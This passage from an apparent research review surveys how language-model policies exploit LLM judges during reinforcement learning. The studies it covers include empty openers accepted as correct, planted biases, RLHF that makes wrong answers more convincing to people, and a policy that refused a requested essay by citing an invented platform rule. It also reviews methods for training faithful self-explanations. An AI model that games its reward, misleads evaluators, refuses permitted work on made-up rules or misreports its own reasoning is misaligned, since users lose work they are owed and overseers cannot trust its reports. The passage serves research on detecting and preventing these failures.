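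The gap is normally negative. If it is −0.3, a typical token is e^−0.3, or about 0.74, times as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. This is a good target because replies written with the rubric satisfy it much better. On medical prompts, even the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't.

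In each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and a developer should have stopped training at that point.

This signal can detect a policy that is fooling the judge, but probably not one that is exploiting flaws in the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's replies when it judged without the rubric. The policy was learning to satisfy the rubric, and the signal can't show whether that is desirable. A medical rubric often contains the facts that the reply needs, but when a model has to explain its own conduct, being told to "state the real reason" doesn't help if it can't identify the reason.

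Yang and colleagues try to slow the decline instead. At each training step, their method leaves a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward, using the same selection for every reply in a group, so no shortcut is rewarded every time. On science questions late in training, the stronger judge gave an average score of 57.4% when the reward left out half the criteria and 50.4% when it included all of them.

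But this was still well below the peak of about 70% that the same run reached near step 200. Stopping at the right time would have gained more than the dropout did. Neither remedy changes the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training, which could be combined with either.

### Credit for empty replies

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of judge exploitation that they found by accident. They were training a policy on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each reply with the right answer. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge marked correct.

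The researchers then tested ten such openers and punctuation marks on twelve judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the data set. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of one set of school maths problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space on 58% of a harder set. These errors occurred even though all these judges were given the correct answer for comparison.

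One likely reason is that the judge works out the answer itself and then credits the reply with it, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the medical students' answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the reply and the right answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 88% to zero on the school maths problems, but only from 62% to 50% on more general questions. A judge of explanations usually needs to see the question, so removing it has limited use here.

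Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five runs lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%. This is further evidence that repeated calls to one judge are not independent checks.

Training the judge on empty replies was the remedy that worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 machine-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary marked answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and still agreed closely with human markers (kappa 0.90). Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, though. Fine-tuning the same base model on those alone, for an earlier judge, had already cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The empty replies helped mainly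 with the worst cases, reducing the highest error rate for any combination of opener and data set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These tests, like those of the ACTA grader, show resistance to one kind of cheating. A judge that rejects "Thought process:" as an answer may still accept a fluent solution with one arithmetic error.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A judge can have a serious flaw that training never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first from each flaw's "exposure", which is the rate at which the policy already produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it.

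Suppose a training step has 256 replies. A phrase that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about 3 undeserved rewards per step. A phrase that appears in 0.5% and always fools the judge produces about 1.3. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second phrase as more dangerous, but the policy will probably learn to exploit the first one sooner.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 patterns of empty reply at different rates, then trained it on maths problems with seven different judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest error rate in only 6. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns and recorded a prediction based on exposure before training. The prediction was correct in all six.

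The planting was necessary because the original policy almost never wrote such replies. Only 19 of 174,760 replies matched any of the 14 patterns, and without planting, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps. This supports the earlier argument that training hardly reinforces very rare phrases. For explanations, strange strings are therefore less of a danger than common habits, such as vagueness or confident guessing, that occur without planting.

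Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the policy seldom solved. On these problems, the exploit may be the only reply in its group with any reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several replies are correct, so an undeserved reward gives little advantage. If a policy has difficulty producing honest explanations of its own conduct, a judge's errors will have more influence on what it learns.

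Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, a rarer pattern can overtake it if the judge accepts the rarer one more often.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses longer replies and more natural faults. Its system, CHERRL, starts with an ordinary judge and adds 0.5 to the reward if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the reply. The original score is always available, so the researchers can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus instead of quality. They planted four preferences (for particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format) in each of two data sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. A Qwen3-4B policy exploited six of the eight.

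| Planted preference | Data set | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature tends to appear in good replies, because training for quality also makes the feature more common. The table fits this explanation, but it has only six cases, and how often the feature appeared overall could explain them too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two preferences the policy never exploited involved features that were rare in those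 data sets.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the policy had trouble producing it. Even when told to use the format, the policy did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The policy that learned to praise itself on HealthBench also performed worse, ending with a score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 at the start and 47.4 when trained without a planted preference.

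Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training log, using only the prompts, rubrics, replies and scores. The best version compared replies from different stages of training and located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step on its own missed three of the six cases. This seems to fit Morley and Walland's expectation that examiners would notice a phrase repeated across many scripts. The agent had an easier task than a real developer would, since each run had a single planted fault with a large bonus.

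### When the evaluator lacks the facts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can make wrong explanations more convincing to people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward usually comes from a model trained to imitate human ratings. The policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Human evaluators, who could consult the story, then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

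Training raised human evaluators' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On a programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments.

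Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model was given the question and the policy's argument but not the story, so it couldn't tell a true argument from a merely plausible one. The policy was given only the beginning of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases, this didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could do little except guess and sound confident.

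When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer policy that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Reward rose too, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The new policy may account for part of the change, because when they kept it but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

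Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but the paper had presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies, but they are only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model can check the facts.

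When a model explains its own conduct, normal grading practice may be closer to the flawed setup than to the corrected one. A judge that reads only the agent's account of why it deleted a test is like a reward model that was not given the story. The agent's log would give the judge some of the missing facts, but there may be no equivalent record to check when a model explains how it reasoned.

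## Training experiments: which judge errors pass into the policy

*Checking the Checkers* reports a study that gives a rough idea of how accurate a judge has to be. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The judges in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues span that whole range.

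The same survey includes cases where a judge's accuracy did not predict how well it trained a policy. One answer checker was far more accurate than another, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that used a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test, yet it trained better policies.

### A lower error rate can do more harm

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one kind of mistake at a time to a program that graded arithmetic perfectly. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a policy trained with correct grading solved 85.6% of them. The policy stalled at 64.3% when the grader also accepted any reply containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

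The difference lies in what each word brought with it. The policy that learned to say "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. The policy that learned to say "python" wrote computer code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

Here *S* is the set of replies that contain the pattern, and *A*\* is the advantage each reply would get from a perfect grader. If *C* is positive, replies with the pattern are better than average. Common patterns with a positive *C* mostly made training stall, and common patterns with a negative *C* made performance collapse. Rare patterns with a negative *C* died out. The exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues predicts which flaw a policy will find first, and conditional advantage helps predict how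 much damage that flaw will do.

If a judge overrates explanations that begin by restating the question, the policy can earn the higher score and still give the right reason. Overrating explanations that give one confident cause does much more harm, because the policy has to hide its uncertainty to earn the higher score.

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. They then narrowed the margin to allow errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The narrower margin accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse policies, perhaps because it pushed them to err in that direction.

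Wrongful rejections did less damage, even when nearly universal. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Training was slower, but both policies still learned to add. One switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

Using the perfect grader for one training step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it for every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A developer who can use a better judge only occasionally may therefore limit the harm without stopping the policy from producing the trigger.

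### Errors about one answer mostly stay with that answer

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that a policy could apply to any sum. Many of a real judge's errors concern one answer to one question, and it is less clear whether these affect anything beyond that answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using 750 questions in a typical run and showing each about five times. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. The graders included an answer key, several judges about as large as the policies, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and artificial graders with planted errors.

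One artificial grader credited an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, it credited 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones received credit. On new questions, it credited 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance. The table compares this with other kinds of error.

| What the grader did | Share of the training effect that reached new questions |
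|---|---|
| Credited an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Credited wrong answers that other judges tended to reject | 9% |
| Credited wrong answers that the judges in general credited | 26% |
| Rejected correct answers, following a strict judge's own pattern | 17–27% |
| Credited wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

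The policy seems to generalise judge errors that are tied to features it can detect in a new question or in its own answer, such as a question asking for a capital city or an answer being long. It can't detect that a judge once made a mistake about a particular film director.

Correct verdicts on single answers hardly affect the policy's answers to new questions either. Even with the answer key or Sonnet as grader, the grader's knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred of those answers. The trained policies chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained on the questions where those answers disagreed most. A grader that knows the facts can still be useful, because it is less likely to reject a whole category by mistake.

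### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on a test list, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. None of these questions appeared in training, but the training set included twelve other questions about former states that Llama answered correctly. A strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of those answers. After training with this judge, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 capitals, but for only 1% of the capitals of present-day countries. Policies trained with the answer key refused 2% of the questions about former states and none about present-day countries.

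Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them.

To confirm the cause, they built a grader that copied another judge's rejections, then set its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else.

| Of the twelve correct answers, number rejected | Former-state capitals that Llama refused | Former-state capitals that Qwen refused |
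|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. But for both models, every run with all twelve rejected refused more than any run with none rejected. Four verdicts in a set of 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of a category.

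The gap between categories was also wider in the trained policies than in the judge's errors. A judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policies trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. So a developer can't estimate the damage from the judge's error rate for each category alone.

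A developer who tracked overall accuracy and abstention would not have noticed the loss, because the judges mainly changed which questions the policies left unanswered. Yue and Vance compared the policies trained with the judges to policies that abstained equally often but were trained on random rejections. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and the comparison policies refused 26.6.

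A second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?", showed the same pattern. On new questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly, the policies trained with the judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### What strictness costs

The judge's errors on former states came from its threshold rather than a lack of knowledge. It gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 96% probability of being correct, but Yue and Vance had set the threshold for accepting an answer at about 98%.

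A strict threshold made sense because, at the usual 50%, the same judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. Llama trained this way gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained with the answer key. Telling the judge to accept only answers that were fully correct and certain reduced the share of Llama's answers it accepted only from 80% to 76%.

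A strict threshold has an unavoidable cost. If a share *ρ* of answers is right and the grader accepts only a share *A*, it must reject at least this share of the right ones:

$$1-\frac{A}{\rho}$$

About 83% of Llama's answers to one set of questions were right. A judge that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones, even if it can tell which are right. The judge's tendencies then determine which right answers it rejects.

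A milder threshold worked better but still led Llama to refuse questions it had been able to answer. When Yue and Vance set two judges to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored nearly as well as at the usual threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But with the two judges, it refused to name 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 4% to 5% after equally strict random rejections. Individual runs with one judge ranged from 10% to 68%.

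GRPO cancels strictness that lowers every reply's score by the same amount. It could not do so here because "I don't know" earned 0.5 whatever the judge's threshold, so a stricter judge made abstaining more rewarding relative to answering. A rubric can have the same effect without an explicit option to abstain. In the deleted-test example, a reply with no substance still scores 0.24 because it makes no false claim. If a strict judge often rejects true reasons, the advantage of giving one shrinks, and the policy has less incentive to be specific.

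### What short answers imply for explanations

All these answers were at most 32 tokens long, and Yue and Vance did no training on open-ended text. They checked how two judges graded longer replies to harmless and harmful requests, but the wrongful rejections did not cluster by category, so the task could not test the effect. It is still unknown whether lost categories also occur with explanations.

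The results on form seem more likely to carry over. Policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. In an extreme case, a smaller policy was trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and it answered 590 of 718 new questions with a single invented sentence that its judge accepted.

A judge sees much more form in an explanation than in a short answer such as "Belgrade", including length, order, tone and any hedging, apology or admission of fault. A policy can reuse any of these features in its next explanation, whatever events it has to explain. For example, if a judge gives extra credit for sounding certain, the policy can use that tone every time, whereas it may learn little that applies elsewhere when a judge wrongly accepts that the deleted test was a duplicate. More of a judge's errors should therefore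 spread in explanation training than in these experiments. Some evidence comes from longer text. In *Checking the Checkers*, a policy trained on scores for its reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when its replies were rephrased.

Showing each prompt only once would probably help with memorised errors, since Yue and Vance found that these formed when the policy saw a question again. It would not protect against lost categories. In their experiments, the policy picked up a strict judge's pattern about as strongly after one pass through 3,840 questions as after five passes through 750.

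Good habits should generalize in the same way as bad ones. Reward from a judge with access to the agent's log might train the policy to check its own record before giving a reason, even though it can't train the policy to explain why it will delete some other file next month.

Changing the form of answers can also improve them. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences, at about twice the previous length. Of the questions it had got wrong before training and still attempted afterward, it now answered about a third correctly. When it was trained with the answer key as grader, that figure was 12%.

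For factual questions, Yue and Vance suggest using no judge. They rewarded each policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining if there was no such answer. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points of the answer key on a 100-point scale, and it lost only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. But it is a poor fit for a model's explanations of its own conduct. A model asked 32 times how it added 36 and 59 might falsely answer every time that it carried the 1, and the vote would reward that explanation because it is consistent.

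### Errors that judges share

*Checking the Checkers*, which covers work up to September 2026, reviews methods for combining judges to offset one judge's peculiarities, but nobody had yet tested these methods in reinforcement learning. Yue and Vance then trained policies on the majority vote of five judges, with the vote made as strict as a single strict judge. The vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the policies refused to answer for 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

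The panel separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately than any of its members did. But the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Voting removed the errors that only one judge made, which hardly passed into the policy anyway, and kept the shared ones.

Other studies have measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, their votes are worth about this many independent ones:

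$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they counted as only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391).

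*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a slightly better figure, 3.5 effective votes from ten judges. Using different models helps somewhat. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

A panel might be more useful for avoiding excessive strictness. Because their panel was more accurate, Yue and Vance could have loosened it until it accepted as many wrong answers as a moderately strict single judge. It would then have rejected only two to four of the twelve former-state answers, while single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a policy with this looser panel.

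### Telling replies to one prompt apart

A judge can also fail by giving the same score to replies that differ in quality. Suppose eight explanations of the deleted test all leave out the real reason, but one comes close by saying the test "kept causing trouble with refunds". A judge that answers true or false marks all eight as not meeting the criterion. If they also tie on the other criteria, the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 might give the closest reply a 4 and the rest a 1, which gives advantages of +2.65 and −0.38.

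Partial ties lose information too. If six replies score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Each tied reply gets an advantage of +0.47, so training reinforces the best and worst of them equally.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judge ratings from 0 to 10 train better policies than true-or-false verdicts. They trained two policies of under 2 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using a smaller and a larger judge, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results on four test sets. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They also trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four of its settings. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating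 one point off counts as 90% right, but accuracy clearly did not predict which format would train the better policy.

Ties explain only part of the result. In one medical setting, all eight replies tied in 38.8% of groups when GPT-OSS-20B gave bare verdicts, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting policies scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). If ties were the main problem, losing over a third of the groups should have had a visible effect, though the tie figures come from a single run.

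Finer scores can also break ties that ought to stand, and GRPO turns even a stray one-point difference into a full-sized update.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that critiques worked best after the verdict because a weak judge that writes its critique first may make a mistake and then follow it. This could explain why a critique before the verdict does worse, but not why a critique after the verdict does better than none. A judge writes from left to right, so text after the verdict can't change it. The advantage over no critique must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

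With sixteen replies and ten criteria, judging all the criteria in one call per reply takes 16 calls, while judging each criterion separately takes 160. Separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The combined call affected the smaller judge worst. It became more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the rubric, and on science questions the share of groups with no differences in reward rose from 3–5% to 25–34%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, each method produced the better policy in two of four comparisons.

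### Judges that reason before scoring

Many recent judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared them with judges that score directly. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its scores to fine-tune smaller judges based on Qwen3. Most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and the reference judge graded the results.

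| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Did the reference judge's scores for the policy stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric from the reference judge | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasons, without imitating the reference judge | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasons, without imitating the reference judge | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasons in imitation of the reference judge | 0.859 | Yes |
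| 8B, reasons in imitation of the reference judge | 0.893 | Yes |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha on fixed replies, and they don't predict the results in the last column. Policies trained with the judge that agreed most with the reference learned to fool it and then scored badly with the reference judge. This did not happen with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had lower agreement. With larger judges that score replies directly, the decline came later but still happened.

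The replies behind the last two rows are worse than their scores suggest. One Llama policy's scores from the reference judge rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. By step 1,100, the policy had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, saying that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a fake end-of-reply marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. GPT-OSS-120B gave the reply 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 replies they read, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help.

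The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's replies to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, ranking the policy above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 model. This policy made up requirements that its own reply met and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

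GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two unrelated judges would. The policies trained from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark. Still, a second judge from the same company is not a safe check on the first.

The experiment therefore shows that a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning can train a policy to get high scores from the reference judge, not that reasoning judges train better policies. One plausible reason for the high scores is that the smaller judge picked up the reference judge's weaknesses, so both overrated the same answers.

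The refusal is also a false explanation of the policy's own conduct, because the rule it cited for not writing the essay did not exist. GPT-OSS-120B had no list of the platform's actual rules to check the explanation against, and it accepted it.

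## Rewards that check an explanation against what the model does

A judge with a list of the platform's real rules could have rejected that refusal, but no document like that would show whether a model carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. If one model carried it and another only claimed to, a judge that read only their identical explanations would have to give both the same score.

Such a judge can reward plausibility, or how convincing an explanation sounds. Training on its scores makes explanations more faithful only when the true reason is also the one that sounds best, and often it isn't. For example, a model that chose an answer because the user suggested it will sound more convincing if it gives a reason from the subject itself. A reward for faithfulness therefore needs outside evidence, most of which comes from changing something and seeing what the model does.

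### Inserting a factor to see whether it matters

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert one factor into a prompt and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose a reason. The model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If it switches to saying that Jordan wanted to take credit when "secretly" is added before "stayed late", the added word caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt is different. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

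| Did the word change the answer? | Does the explanation mention the word? | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | The model disclosed a real influence |
| Yes | No | 0 | The model left out a real influence |
| No | Yes | 0 | The model cited a word that made no difference |
| No | No | 1 | The model rightly left the word out |

To measure faithfulness over a whole data set, the researchers calculate the correlation between influence and mention. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of examples in the four rows, from top to bottom, the correlation is

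$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A model that always mentions the insertion has *b* = *d* = 0, and one that never does has *a* = *c* = 0. In both cases, the model's mentions never vary, so they give no information about which insertions mattered. The numerator and denominator are both zero, which makes the correlation undefined, and researchers treat it as zero.

The average reward is easier to game than the correlation. If only 10% of insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned them would average 0.9. Cheah and colleagues therefore balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, and a model that always or never mentions them averages 0.5. Balancing also works well with GRPO. All sixteen explanations in a group concern the same insertion, so training reinforces mentions in half of the groups and discourages them in the other half.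 If the policy mentions insertions equally often in both halves, these effects cancel on average, and it can increase its reward only by distinguishing insertions that changed the answer from those that didn't.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each on one of two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, usually an adverb or adjective. The other was someone's opinion in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The table shows the correlations.

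| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

On balanced data, if a model errs equally often in both directions and is right in a share *s* of cases, the correlation is 2*s* − 1. A correlation of 0.664 therefore corresponds to being right about 83% of the time, and 0.070 to about 54%, which is close to guessing. The training worked on familiar tasks. The 0.691 is high, but it comes from one of four settings, and the training generalized much less in the other three.

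Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The best result was 0.178 for Llama, up from 0.048. In their discussion, Cheah and colleagues say this came from training on random words and testing on opinions, but their results table lists it under training on opinions and testing on random words. The direction matters because they cite the result as a hint that Llama learned a general rule about disclosing influences. For Qwen, training on opinions left the score on random words unchanged.

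Being able to predict an influence was not enough to make a model disclose it. The researchers used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, which raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence above 0.5. The models' explanations still included claims that the inserted word did not affect the decision.

One weakness is that the influence labels came from the models before training. As a model changes, a word that used to change its answer may stop doing so, but the reward will still depend on the explanation mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting toward the old labels. They did not measure this drift, or whether the models became worse at the tasks.

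### What counts as a mention

Cheah and colleagues looked for two kinds of gaming. A model might copy large parts of the prompt so that the inserted word was bound to appear, but they found no significant increase in copying. It might also write less to avoid mentioning a word by accident, and explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this "risk-averse" and note that shorter explanations may leave out context a human overseer needs.

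A more basic problem is that a program detects mentions by matching words, so it misses synonyms and gives credit for any use of a matching word. In one example, Qwen had to say whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "no", but switched to "maybe" when the prompt added that a colleague had chosen "maybe". After training, its explanation gave ordinary reasons for "maybe" and then added that the colleague's answer was correct. This earned the full reward, although the explanation presents the colleague as agreeing with the answer rather than causing it. An explanation that said "my colleague's opinion played no part" would also earn the full reward.

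A language-model judge could distinguish these, but it might also credit an influence that the explanation only hints at. Under the two-sided reward, a policy that hints at an influence in every explanation still averages 0.5 even if the judge counts each hint as a mention, because it gains when the influence was real and loses when it wasn't. But a policy that can detect when it was influenced could hint only in those cases and earn the full reward without ever stating the influence clearly.

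### Predicting the model's other answers

Another approach tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this test to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Training favors reasoning that leads to correct predictions, and gives more weight to cases where the simulator would have been wrong without the reasoning.

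For cues, the researchers use the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. As with the correlation, a model whose explanations always report an influence scores zero. Training raised this measure by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. The training worked on cues that favored an answer but did not generalize to cues that argued against one. On more general variations, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training discourages a model from concealing the professor's influence, but not from relying on the professor.

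*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for accurately describing how it handles a whole category of requests. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it would not respond to requests that invoked discrimination, but then produced an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. After this training, another model that read such descriptions predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%.

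The same method can train the behavior to match the description, which cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. But a policy can game any reward for consistency by behaving more simply, which makes it easier to describe. Pres and colleagues note that a model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb" would be easy to predict but not very useful. Training should therefore change only the description when the goal is an honest account of existing behavior.

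*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less encouraging results. It compared explanations from two Qwen models before and after training, using five simulators that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The trained explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behavior were often wrong. A weak simulator may still gain from such claims because it has little else to go on. A developer who used only a weak simulator as the reward might therefore reinforce explanations that mislead better-informed readers.

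### Explanations that help people decide

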